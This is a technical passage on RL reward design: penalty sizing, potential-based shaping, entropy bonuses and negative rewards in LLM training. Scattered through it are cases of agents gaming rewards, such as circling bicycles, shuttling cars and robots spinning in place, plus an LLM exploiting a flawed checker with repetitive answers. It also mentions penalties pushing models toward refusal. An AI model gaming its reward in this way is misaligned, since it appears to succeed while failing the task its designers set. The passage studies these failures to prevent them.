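If the environment is partly random, even the best policy may sometimes fail. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension for this case. Safe actions allow the agent to keep its total probability of failure below p, while fatal actions lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does next. One condition on the penalty is

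C > [r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)r_min] / (qγ^H − p)

The formula makes sense only if qγ^H is greater than p, so fatal actions must be clearly riskier than safe ones. The paper also says that q can't exceed p, which would make this condition impossible to meet. But that isn't true when every action is either clearly safe or clearly dangerous, which is when the formula is useful.

If p is 1 percent, q is 50 percent, H is 10, γ is 0.99 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the one-off penalty is about 124, which also meets the second condition in the paper. When failure is certain, the penalty is 10.6.

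A designer may also want to allow a certain amount of risk. Massiani and colleagues show with a small example that a fixed penalty can't reliably do this. The agent can stay where it is for no reward or take an action that gives a reward of 1 and then leads to failure. Under the example's risk limit, the best policy takes the risky action exactly 10 percent of the time.

The best policy always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, both actions are worth the same, so every mixture of them is optimal, including always failing. A fixed penalty is therefore unsuitable for targeting a particular exit rate, and a method with an explicit limit on risk is a better choice.

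### Learning the penalty during training

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe, whatever the task rewards are. A policy is "safe" here if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as small as possible. The method applies to tasks that always end, either safely or unsafely.

They bound the penalty using two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest expected time before an episode ends, under any policy that eventually ends it. Controllability measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. It is the smallest nonzero difference between two policies in their probability of ending safely, written K here to avoid confusion with the cost C. A penalty P is large enough if

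P > (r_max − r_min) · D / K

Before an episode ends, one policy can collect at most (r_max − r_min) · D more reward than another. If it is also riskier, its failure rate is at least K higher, so it loses at least K · P more to the penalty. This argument requires r_min to be zero or negative. If all rewards are positive, zero should replace r_min, because a policy that ends the episode safely after one step earns far less than r_min · D.

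Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and D is 50 steps. If the agent can choose between certain safety and certain failure, K is 1 and the bound is 50. If it can only reduce the risk of failure from 3 percent to 1 percent, K is 0.02 and the bound rises to 2,500. When the agent has little control over its safety, the penalty has to be very large to make the small improvement worthwhile.

K and D are hard to measure in a large environment, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard. Their practical algorithm estimates a penalty from the agent's learned values instead. The group's latest version, which Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, works as follows:

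1. The agent keeps track of the lowest and highest state values it has estimated.
2. It subtracts the lowest from the highest.
3. It uses the difference as the penalty for unsafe transitions while it continues to learn the task.

This adds no new settings to tune, and because it changes only the rewards, it works with many learning algorithms. But it needs estimates of state values, which plain REINFORCE doesn't produce.

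The penalty affects the values that determine it. Suppose the highest value is 1 and, from the worst state, the agent fails with probability f and otherwise earns nothing. Ignoring discounting, the lowest value is −fP. The penalty settles where it equals the difference between these values, P = 1 + fP, which gives P = 1 / (1 − f). It is 2 when the agent fails half the time and 10 when it fails 90 percent of the time. If failure is certain, the penalty keeps growing unless discounting limits it. Logging the learned penalty and setting an upper limit is therefore sensible.

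In a grid with lava, the agent had to reach a goal while sometimes slipping in a random direction. A fairly small penalty was enough when the agent didn't slip, but when it slipped more often, it learned a larger penalty and took a longer, safer route. It started next to the lava, so no penalty could prevent every failure.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested their method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards. Combined with TRPO, it learned safer policies than the methods they compared it with. In one difficult task, the other methods earned high returns but collided fairly often. The learned penalty greatly reduced collisions but also lowered returns.

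In tests of a range of fixed penalties on a simpler task, penalties that were too small led to unsafe policies, while those that were too large slowed learning.

### Penalties with an entropy bonus

Soft Actor-Critic and some other algorithms use an entropy bonus scaled by a temperature, α. The best policy is then a softmax of the action values divided by α, which gives every action a nonzero probability, so no finite penalty can reduce the probability of leaving to exactly zero.

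In the three-action example, the best policy has these exit probabilities:

| Reward for leaving | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 percent | 9.0 percent |
| −1 | 0.004 percent | 0.49 percent |

If the reward stays at −1, doubling the temperature makes exits about 120 times as common. At any temperature α, lowering the reward for leaving by 2.3α reduces exits to about a tenth.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) proves that a large enough finite penalty can make the probability of every unsafe action as small as the designer likes. In the proof, the penalty needed to keep that probability below a given limit grows linearly with the temperature. The paper also proves that above some finite penalty, the most likely action in every viable state is safe. A designer who trains with an entropy bonus can therefore deploy a policy that always takes the most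 likely action.

If failure ends the episode, the agent loses any entropy bonuses it would have collected later. This loss acts as an additional penalty that grows with the temperature.

The entropy bonus can make the final policy more cautious. Massiani and colleagues trained a simulated pendulum without noise and then added random disturbances to its actions. At one noise level, policies trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16 percent of episodes on average, while those trained at 0.5 avoided it in every episode.

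Too much caution can stop the agent from doing the task. In another experiment, a one-legged hopping robot was trained with a large penalty for falling, given as 500 in one place and 300 in another. At high temperatures, some runs learned to hop slowly, while others learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright, the same outcome as idling in the three-action example. Language models can similarly respond to large penalties by refusing to answer.

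### A procedure for choosing the penalty

1. **Estimate the delay.** In a simulator, save the states leading up to each exit and restart from them using the most cautious script you have. The earliest state from which it never recovers gives an estimate of H. A clumsy script will make H too large. For a vehicle, the stopping time gives a rough upper limit.
2. **Shorten the delay if it is long.** Look for an earlier sign that failure is unavoidable, and apply the penalty and end the episode there. Remove any positive rewards that the agent can earn after that point.
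3. **Calculate the one-off bound.** It is [(r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max] / (1 − γ). If every reward is positive and the learning rule has no baseline, set r_min to zero. Do the same if episodes have a time limit, because an agent near the limit has little future reward to lose.
4. **Check whether you need a penalty.** If the bound is zero or negative with the true r_min, the best policy already stays inside. Try a baseline first. If you still want a penalty to help learning, use the bound with r_min set to zero.
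5. **Start just above the bound and run several seeds.** Log how often the agent finishes, idles and leaves, along with the update weights on fatal actions.
6. **Raise the penalty only if exits persist.** First check that the critic is accurate and that the exits are avoidable. If fatal actions still get positive weights, or a risky policy still earns more than a safe one, double the penalty and run the same seeds again. If their weights are already negative, give the agent more time to learn before changing anything.
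7. **Recalculate after other changes.** A lower discount factor, a longer delay, more randomness or a higher entropy temperature can all make the old penalty too small.

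## When a penalty changes the task

A large enough exit penalty keeps the best policy inside the permitted region, but it can also change what that policy does there, for example by making idling better than finishing. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, describes a family of extra rewards that never change which policy is best, whatever their size. Comparing an exit penalty with these rewards shows when the penalty changes the task.

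### Shaping that can't change the best policy

Potential-based shaping begins with a potential Φ, a number that the designer assigns to each state, usually higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof that this is safe is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over N steps, the discounted total of the extra rewards is

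[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it, and the terms for the other states between s₀ and s_N cancel in the same way. In an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of all policies stays the same.

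In a lecture also called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) goes through the original proof, which works state by state. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best.

For REINFORCE, potential-based shaping is therefore a baseline. The return from step t onward falls by Φ(sₜ) whichever action the agent takes. In the three-action example, a potential of 0.6 at the start and zero at the end turns the rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 into 0.4, 0 and −0.4. So shaping can give bad actions negative updates without changing the task.

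Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a similar result for Q-learning. An agent with shaping makes the same updates to its estimated returns as an agent without shaping whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. The two agents also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided their choices depend only on the differences between estimates. The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate that the agent can correct through experience.

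*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a badly guessed potential can still slow learning by any amount, because the theorem covers only which policies are best, not how quickly an agent finds them.

### Why other extra rewards have no such guarantee

The 1999 paper also proves that only two kinds of change to the rewards keep the right policy best in every task. The designer can add a potential-based term or multiply all the rewards by a positive number. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that added rewards must still be potential-based even if the designer has certain kinds of partial knowledge about how actions change the state.

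To see why, suppose the agent can end the episode directly from state s, or move to state u and end it from there. If the extra rewards have the same discounted total on both routes for every choice of s and u, they are potential-based, and the potential of each state is minus the extra reward for ending directly from it. If they aren't potential-based, the totals differ by some amount d for at least one pair of states. Now take a task where the original rewards have a discounted total d/2 higher on the route with the lower extra total. Adding the extra rewards makes the other route better by d/2, which changes the best policy.

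For instance, u could be a state outside the region, with a penalty of 1 for leaving it. If passing through u originally earned 0.5 more than ending directly, the penalty makes the direct route better.

An exit penalty that isn't potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged, as a penalty for leaving does in the three-action example, where finishing is still the best action. But the theorem implies that the designer has to know something about the task to be sure that such a penalty won't change the best policy.

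### The last state of an episode

In tasks that end, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't vanish, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the first ending now earns 1,000γ and the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the wrong ending whenever γ is above about 0.10.

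The solution is to set the potential of the last state to zero. Setting the last shaping reward to zero isn't enough, because the potentials of the states just before the endings can differ in the same way. With several agents, a nonzero final potential can also create a new equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. In a two-agent game that Grześ analyses, a large enough potential on an outcome worth −10 makes that outcome an equilibrium.

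Grześ also applies the rule to episodes that stop at a time limit. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) kept the ordinary potential at the limit because their task hadn't ended. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the leftover was at most 4 percent of the largest potential. It could be much larger with a short time limit.

The potential may also change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving a potential while the agent learns.

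### An exit penalty written as a potential

Suppose the potential is 0 inside the region and −1 outside, with γ = 0.9. These are the extra rewards for an agent that leaves, stays outside for two more steps and comes back:

| Step | Extra reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | −0.90 | −0.900 |
| Stays outside | +0.10 | +0.090 |
| Stays outside | +0.10 | +0.081 |
| Returns | +1.00 | +0.729 |
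| Total | | 0 |

The agent gets the whole penalty back. A penalty like this is useful if leaving is merely unpromising, but it can't make leaving worse than it already was.

If leaving ends the episode, the potential outside has to be zero, so the penalty disappears. Raising the potential inside to 1 penalizes leaving by 1, but it penalizes finishing by the same amount, so the total for every episode falls by exactly 1. A potential-based penalty therefore can't apply to one ending and not to another.

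Shaping can reward a fatal step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar studied a 9-by-9 grid crossed by a line of lava with a single gap. Their potentials rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and touching the lava ended the episode, so its potential was also 0. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava gave a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step toward the goal gave about +0.12. The shaping rewards add up to the same total over a whole episode either way, so entering the lava was never the best policy. But in early training, the potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled the number of deaths in lava.

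That potential also didn't speed up learning, but one based on the shortest path around obstacles did in an experiment with ten seeds per condition. Adding 1 to either potential would penalize stepping into lava, but it would also penalize the final step into the goal.

### When a lasting penalty is harmless

An exit penalty that the agent never gets back changes the objective, but it doesn't always change the best policy. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the original rewards, and let C(π) be the expected discounted penalty it incurs, which is never negative. Suppose some optimal policy π* never leaves the region, so C(π*) = 0. Then for every policy π,

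J(π) − C(π) ≤ J(π) ≤ J(π*) = J(π*) − C(π*)

So π* is still optimal after the penalty. Another policy can tie with it only if both inequalities are equalities, which means that policy was also optimal before the penalty and also never leaves. The penalty therefore makes the optimal policies that leave suboptimal and keeps the others optimal.

This holds for any penalty size and any task length, and all we need to know about the environment is that π* stays inside. The minimum sizes in "Setting the size of the penalty" matter when the original rewards might make leaving worthwhile.

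A similar argument bounds the loss when staying inside isn't quite optimal. Suppose the best policy that never leaves earns δ less than the best policy overall. It incurs no penalty, so the policy that is best under the penalised reward must have a penalised return at least as high. That policy's original return is at least as high as its penalised return, so it is at most δ below the original optimum, however large the penalty is.

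Both arguments assume that some policy never leaves and that the agent can represent it. An agent with a limited view may be unable to tell a safe state from a dangerous one. Under an entropy bonus, even the best policy sometimes leaves, so the penalty changes which policy is best.

### When the best policy does change

Suppose that in the three-action example, an agent that tries to finish accidentally leaves the region 20 percent of the time and receives the reward for leaving. Idling still carries no risk of leaving.

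| Reward for leaving | Expected reward for trying to finish | Reward for idling | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.6 | Try to finish |
| −1 | 0.60 | 0.6 | Tie |
| −5 | −0.20 | 0.6 | Idle |

With a reward of −5, an agent that learns perfectly will idle, and better exploration or a better baseline won't change that. The agent loses 0.24 as measured by the original rewards, and a larger penalty can't increase that loss because the agent can always idle.

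Sometimes the agent crosses the boundary on purpose because doing so earns more reward. Suppose a delivery earns 10 and each step costs 1. The direct route takes 4 steps and crosses the boundary, while the inside route takes 7. Without a penalty, the direct route earns 6 and the inside route earns 3, so any exit penalty above 3 makes the inside route better. If the inside route is blocked, a penalty above 6 makes it best not to deliver.

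Whether the detour is a fault depends on why the boundary is there. The designer wants the detour if people are walking on the other side. But if the boundary only marks where the simulation data end, the penalty makes the agent give up 3 points for a reason that may not apply to the real machine.

### Adding a constant to every reward

In an endless task, adding c to every reward raises every policy's return by c / (1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same. In an episode of N steps, it adds

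c · (1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ)

or cN if there is no discounting. That is harmless if every episode has the same length. If the agent can affect the length, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones. With γ = 0.99, adding 0.1 per step is worth 0.96 over 10 steps and 8.7 over 200.

A correction on the last step can make the change neutral. The designer adds c on every earlier step and c / (1 − γ) on the last. In this example, the last step gets 10 instead of 0.1, so every episode's discounted return rises by exactly 10, whatever its length. The correction has to apply to every ending, including the bad ones. The corrected change is the same as potential-based shaping with a constant potential of −10 before the end.

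Adversarial imitation learning shows what can happen without this correction. An agent learns to copy an expert, while a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert. The agent's reward is a function of D. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that common versions implicitly assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends, so the sign of the function matters.

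One common reward is −log(1 − D), which is always positive. Suppose the expert finishes in five steps, and an agent that copies it perfectly gets D = 0.5 on each step. With γ = 0.99, that agent earns about 3.4. An agent that wanders forever with D = 0.1 earns about 10.5, even though its behaviour is easy to tell apart from the expert's.

The reward log D is always negative and has the opposite problem. If the expert's task takes 50 steps, an agent that copies the expert perfectly earns about −27, while one that ends the episode on its first step with D = 0.1 earns −2.3. Positive rewards can suit tasks where the aim is to survive, and negative ones tasks where the aim is to finish quickly, but the formula then supplies information that should come from the expert.

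*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* instead learns a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this can hinder learning when an episode can end in several ways and only some complete the task, because a crash and a success then need different values.

### Negative step rewards and early endings

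A penalty on each step can make failing quickly score higher than succeeding slowly. In *Optimal navigation in two-dimensional flows*, Parfenyev (2026) trained agents to reach a target in moving water as fast as possible. In one flow, the best route took about 12 units of time. If the reward only penalized time, hitting the edge of the area after 1 unit would score −1, while reaching the target would score about −12.

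Parfenyev's reward includes a potential-like term for progress toward the target. Hitting the edge ends the episode with a penalty of twice the maximum episode time, which is more time than the agent could save by stopping early. The penalty doesn't rule out any successful route, because an agent that hits the edge can't reach the target. In testing, more than 99 percent of attempts reached the target.

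The open-source library legged_gym, which engineers use to train walking robots in simulation, offers a different solution. Its reward combines positive terms for following commands with negative terms for faults such as jerky movements. An untrained robot may get a negative total on nearly every step, so falling over immediately would increase its return. An optional setting replaces any negative step total with zero, so that a longer episode can't score worse than a shorter one. The code adds any penalty for falling after this replacement, so that penalty still counts.

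Clipping also changes the task. Suppose a lurching movement earns −5 on one step and +1 on the next, while a steady one earns +0.4 on both. The steady movement has the higher total, 0.8 compared with −4, but clipping negative rewards to zero raises the lurching movement's total to 1. Clipping also gives a step worth −0.1 the same reward as one worth −5, which removes some of the information the robot needs early in training.

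### Positive step rewards and lingering

The best-known example of an agent collecting rewards without doing its task comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded riding toward the goal but didn't penalise riding away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

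Klassen uses a simplified version in which each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal, one step forward and one step back earn +1 in total, so the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating them. A penalty of 3 for each step back restores the original total of −2 and makes the shaping potential-based.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a bonus of this kind, which rewarded progress but did not penalize retreat. By their calculation, moving back and forth between two cells earned about 2.0 after discounting, comparable to the return for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with the bonus learned the task.

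A one-time bonus avoids this accumulation, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that it can still change which route is best.

Even proper shaping can make the training log misleading. In the grid experiments, an agent that stands still at the start for 324 steps collects 3.24 in undiscounted shaping rewards, while one that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 2.0, including the task reward. With discounting, the totals are about 0.96 and 1.8, so the agent that reaches the goal scores higher. A plot of the undiscounted shaped reward would fall as the agent learned the task.

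In *Sight Over Site* (2025), Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues trained an inspection robot to find a position from which it could see a target. The robot received up to 0.2 per step for facing the target, 10 for success, and −10 for a collision or for reaching the 100-step limit. During training, it often turned back and forth on the spot until it reached that limit.

The final reward also subtracts 0.05 per step, which leaves at most 0.15 per step for facing the target. Turning on the spot for a whole episode then earns at most about 5, including the −10 at the end. A success earns roughly 15, because the robot also gets rewards for approaching a good viewpoint, so turning on the spot wasn't the best policy for a skilled robot. But for a robot that either succeeds or collides early, setting off is better only if it succeeds more than about 60 percent of the time, and an untrained robot probably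 succeeds far less often.

Kuhlmann and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 for staying in nearly the same place for more than three steps, which brings the total reward for turning on the spot below −40. The penalty is close to harmless in the sense of the proof, since an efficient route rarely requires staying still that long. The exception is when the robot starts out facing the wrong way, because it can turn only 45 degrees per step and needs four steps to turn around. Another option would be to reward changes in how well the robot faces the target, so that turning away would cancel the reward for turning back.

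A reward function can favour lingering even when its final rewards look large. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small simulated car to escape from narrow dead ends. The goal was worth 500, a collision −100 and a crash −500. The car also received a reward on each step for its speed, turning rate and movement toward the exit. Xiong and colleagues chose the final rewards to be far larger than anything the car could gain from these terms.

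With these settings, however, a car that shuttles back and forth at full speed with its wheels turned hard earns about 4.6 per step, or about 2,300 over a 500-step episode. With the discount factor of 0.99, that total is 455, while driving straight to a goal 50 steps away earns about 385. The trained car still escaped from more dead ends than the conventional planners did, so this incentive didn't stop it from learning the task. If a similar agent began to shuttle, the incentive would be a good first thing to check.

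### The order of the outcomes

A designer can give a positive reward for leaving the region and still have an agent that stays inside. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a drone to fly past obstacles to a goal. A flight could end in four ways:

| Ending | Reward | After subtracting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 2.0 | 1.5 |
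| Leaves the permitted area | 0.16 | −0.34 |
| Comes too close to an obstacle | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| Still flying after 480 steps | −1.0 | −1.5 |

The reward also included a penalty of 0.001 per step and some other small terms. Hovering for the whole flight therefore lowered the total reward by about 1.5, and leaving the area gave a much higher total. Reaching the goal gave a higher total still, even at the last moment. In 1,000 simulated flights at up to 3 metres per second, the trained drone reached the goal 989 times and never left the area.

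Subtracting 0.5 from all four rewards makes the reward for leaving negative, as the last column shows. Since every flight ends exactly once, this doesn't change the best policy when there is no discounting. It would affect REINFORCE without a baseline, but Dutta and colleagues used PPO with a critic.

The gaps between the rewards matter as well as their order, because the drone can't be sure of succeeding. Suppose each attempt either reaches the goal or hits an obstacle, and ignore the small step rewards. Trying is better than leaving the area if the chance of success is above about 4 percent. If hitting an obstacle gave a reward of −0.9, the four endings would keep the same order, but the drone would need a 37 percent chance of success to make trying worthwhile. Early in training, it would then do better to fly out of the area. The inspection robot had a worse version of this problem, because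 it lost 10 points for a collision and could earn rewards by staying where it was.

### Checklist before adding a penalty

1. **Find out what the best policy does without the penalty.** Use the method in check 6. If the best policy never leaves the region, a penalty of any size is harmless to the objective.
2. **Decide whether leaving is really bad.** If it is only a sign that the agent is heading the wrong way, use a potential and set it to zero in the last state. If leaving does real harm, use a lasting penalty and accept that it may change the best policy.
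3. **Write down the total return for every ending.** Include success, leaving, crashing and running out of time, and add the step rewards the agent would collect on the way. Check that the totals are in the order you want for both short and long episodes.
4. **Look for a loop that pays.** Find the harmless action or short cycle with the highest reward, and work out what the agent would earn by repeating it until the time limit. If that beats finishing, reduce the step reward or replace it with a difference of potentials.
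5. **Allow for accidents.** Multiply the penalty by the chance that a competent agent leaves by mistake. If the result is larger than the gap between finishing and idling, the best policy is to idle.
6. **Work out the success rate at which trying becomes worthwhile.** If a beginner is well below it, start with easier episodes or make failure less costly.
7. **Be careful with constants.** If episodes vary in length, subtract the constant from the return inside the learning rule, or add the matching correction at every ending.
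8. **Log the original task reward separately.** Judge the agent by that figure and by how often it finishes, because the shaped reward can rise while the agent gets worse at the task.

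## Negative rewards in training language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the whole answer is an episode. With verifiable rewards, a program scores the finished answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem or by running unit tests on code. The usual scores are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so no reward is negative. Under plain REINFORCE, the model would learn only from correct answers, because a reward of 0 leaves the policy unchanged. Most training methods avoid this by comparing each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same question.

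### How a reward of zero becomes a negative update

GRPO weights the update for every token in an answer by the answer's group-relative advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If a share p of the group is correct, the average reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). As *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows, the weights then simplify to

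- correct answer: √((1 − p) / p)
- wrong answer: −√(p / (1 − p))

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same result in terms of the number of correct answers. In a group of eight, the weights are:

| Correct answers | Weight on each correct answer | Weight on each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

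Wrong answers get negative weights whenever the group contains at least one correct answer. The rarer outcome gets a larger weight per answer, so the positive and negative weights have the same total magnitude.

Giving wrong answers −1 instead of 0 makes no difference here, because both the shift and the stretch cancel.

### Learning from only the correct or only the wrong answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave correct answers a reward of +1 and wrong answers −1, with no baseline. One version of the training used only the correct answers and another used only the wrong ones.

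Plain REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 trains only on correct answers. Training a language model on correct answers alone is therefore a good test of a reward scheme without negatives.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with eight answers per problem. They measured pass@k, the share of test problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also depends on how varied the answers are. These are the results in percent:

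| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
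| Both, with correct answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training on correct answers alone raised accuracy but made the model's answers much less varied. Entropy fell quickly, and with 16 attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems on all three tests than it had before training. On MATH, it failed 8.8 percent of the problems even with 256 attempts, compared with 3.1 percent before training.

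Training on wrong answers alone raised pass@1 almost as much, with no loss at pass@256. The MATH results are the strongest evidence because the other tests are very small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the difference between 50.0 and 53.3 percent is one problem.

The comparison with GRPO and PPO isn't perfectly controlled, because those runs included a small penalty for drifting from the original model and the one-sided runs didn't.

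A language model can improve even if training never reinforces a correct answer, because penalizing a wrong token moves probability mainly to the alternatives that were already most likely. In the three-action example this favours idling, but in a language model it helps if the good alternatives are already fairly likely.

Wrong answers also contain ordinary words and punctuation that the model must not unlearn. Scaling each token's update by 1 − π, where π is the token's probability, helps protect them. A comma with a probability of 99 percent receives only a hundredth of the full update.

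Other ways of suppressing tokens lack this protection. Unlikelihood training, for example, minimizes −log(1 − π). Its push on a token's score is proportional to π, so the same comma would get a push 99 times as large. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that this causes exploding gradients and makes the model unlearn basic language habits such as punctuation.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, training it with its long-reasoning "thinking" mode switched off. Training on wrong answers alone raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 percent, about the same as GRPO and close to the 94.5 percent it scored with thinking on. Training on correct answers alone didn't improve the model. Suppressing wrong answers should work best when a model can already solve the problems, as this one could.

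However, performance declined noticeably when negative-only training ran for hundreds of gradient steps. The version that still rewarded correct answers, at a weight of 0.1, didn't have this problem.

### Different results on other base models

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran the same split on three base models. For comparison, they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that learns from both kinds of answer and skips groups with identical rewards. DAPO improved all three models, but the one-sided versions did not:

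| Base model | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reward fell sharply, then recovered as the model learned to guess answers without reasoning | Reward fluctuated without steady progress, and some output became garbled |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning got worse | Reasoning got worse |

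As in the earlier study, training on correct answers cut entropy, while training on wrong answers kept it high. Training only on correct answers also shortened responses, so much that Qwen3-8B-Base gave only a final answer. This scheme doesn't penalize wrong guesses, because the model never learns from them.

The garbled text has the opposite cause. Each negative update takes probability from a token the model was likely to choose and spreads it over the others. If training on correct answers never reverses this, tokens that make no sense in context gradually become more likely.

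The two studies nearly agree on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they share, where Tang and colleagues found that negative-only training matched DAPO at pass@32. The studies disagree about whether this carries over to other models. Zhu and colleagues found that negative-only training worked on Qwen3-4B, while Tang and colleagues found that it failed on both of their other models and concluded that training needs both correct and incorrect answers.

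One likely reason is that the models had different training beforehand. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen a lot of mathematical reasoning, and Qwen3-4B could already reason well in its thinking mode. Qwen3-8B-Base had no such further training, so its next most likely tokens were probably worse. This doesn't explain the result for the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's answers.

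The amount of training may also matter. Zhu and colleagues saw negative-only training decline after hundreds of updates. They split each batch of 1,024 questions into groups of 256, which gives four updates per batch. Tang and colleagues split batches of 512 into groups of 32, which gives 16 updates per batch, or 4,800 over 300 batches. The studies also used different training problems, and neither tested these explanations separately.

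Studies agree that training on both correct and wrong answers works well when the wrong ones get more weight. Tang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by multiplying the weights on one kind of answer by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. The ratio between the two weights mattered much more than their absolute size. A positive-to-negative ratio of 0.5 gave the best validation results, while more weight on correct answers sped up early progress but reduced variety.

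The weight of 0.1 that Zhu and colleagues gave correct answers is closer to 0.5 than it looks. They applied it to raw rewards, so the balance between correct and wrong answers depends on the model's accuracy. At 75 percent accuracy, the correct answers have a total weight of 0.075 and the wrong ones 0.25, a ratio of 0.3. At 90 percent accuracy, the ratio is 0.9.

In their final comparison, Tang and colleagues found that this weighted method beat DAPO by about one point on each of the three models, averaged over five benchmarks. It is a small improvement, and they picked each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks, but the gain is consistent.

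A penalty's effect on entropy also depends on which tokens it targets. Penalizing the likely tokens in wrong answers more heavily raised entropy, while penalizing the unlikely ones more heavily lowered it. Reducing a likely token's probability frees a lot of probability for alternatives, but when an unlikely token is reduced, most of the freed probability goes to tokens that are already likely.

Tang and colleagues used this to design a method that doubles the weight on likely tokens in wrong answers and on unlikely tokens in correct ones, then gradually removes the extra weight. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the method averaged 48.7 percent, compared with 44.1 for DAPO. Keeping the extra weight for the whole run lowered the AIME 2025 score from 30.4 to 27.1. Negative updates widen the gap between the probabilities computed by the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model,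 and training can collapse if that gap grows too large.

### When the checker makes mistakes

All these results depend on the program grading answers correctly. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, recorded what happened when it didn't. They trained models with a process reward model, a second neural network that scores each step of an answer, and with checks of the final answer on about a tenth of the problems.

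In one run with doubled step scores, a 7-billion-parameter model trained normally for 360 steps. At step 361, the checker began to accept long, highly repetitive answers. By step 365, rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply. Each step was one update, so the collapse took only five updates. Wrong answers had been repetitive well before this, but they did no damage because the training wasn't rewarding the repetition.

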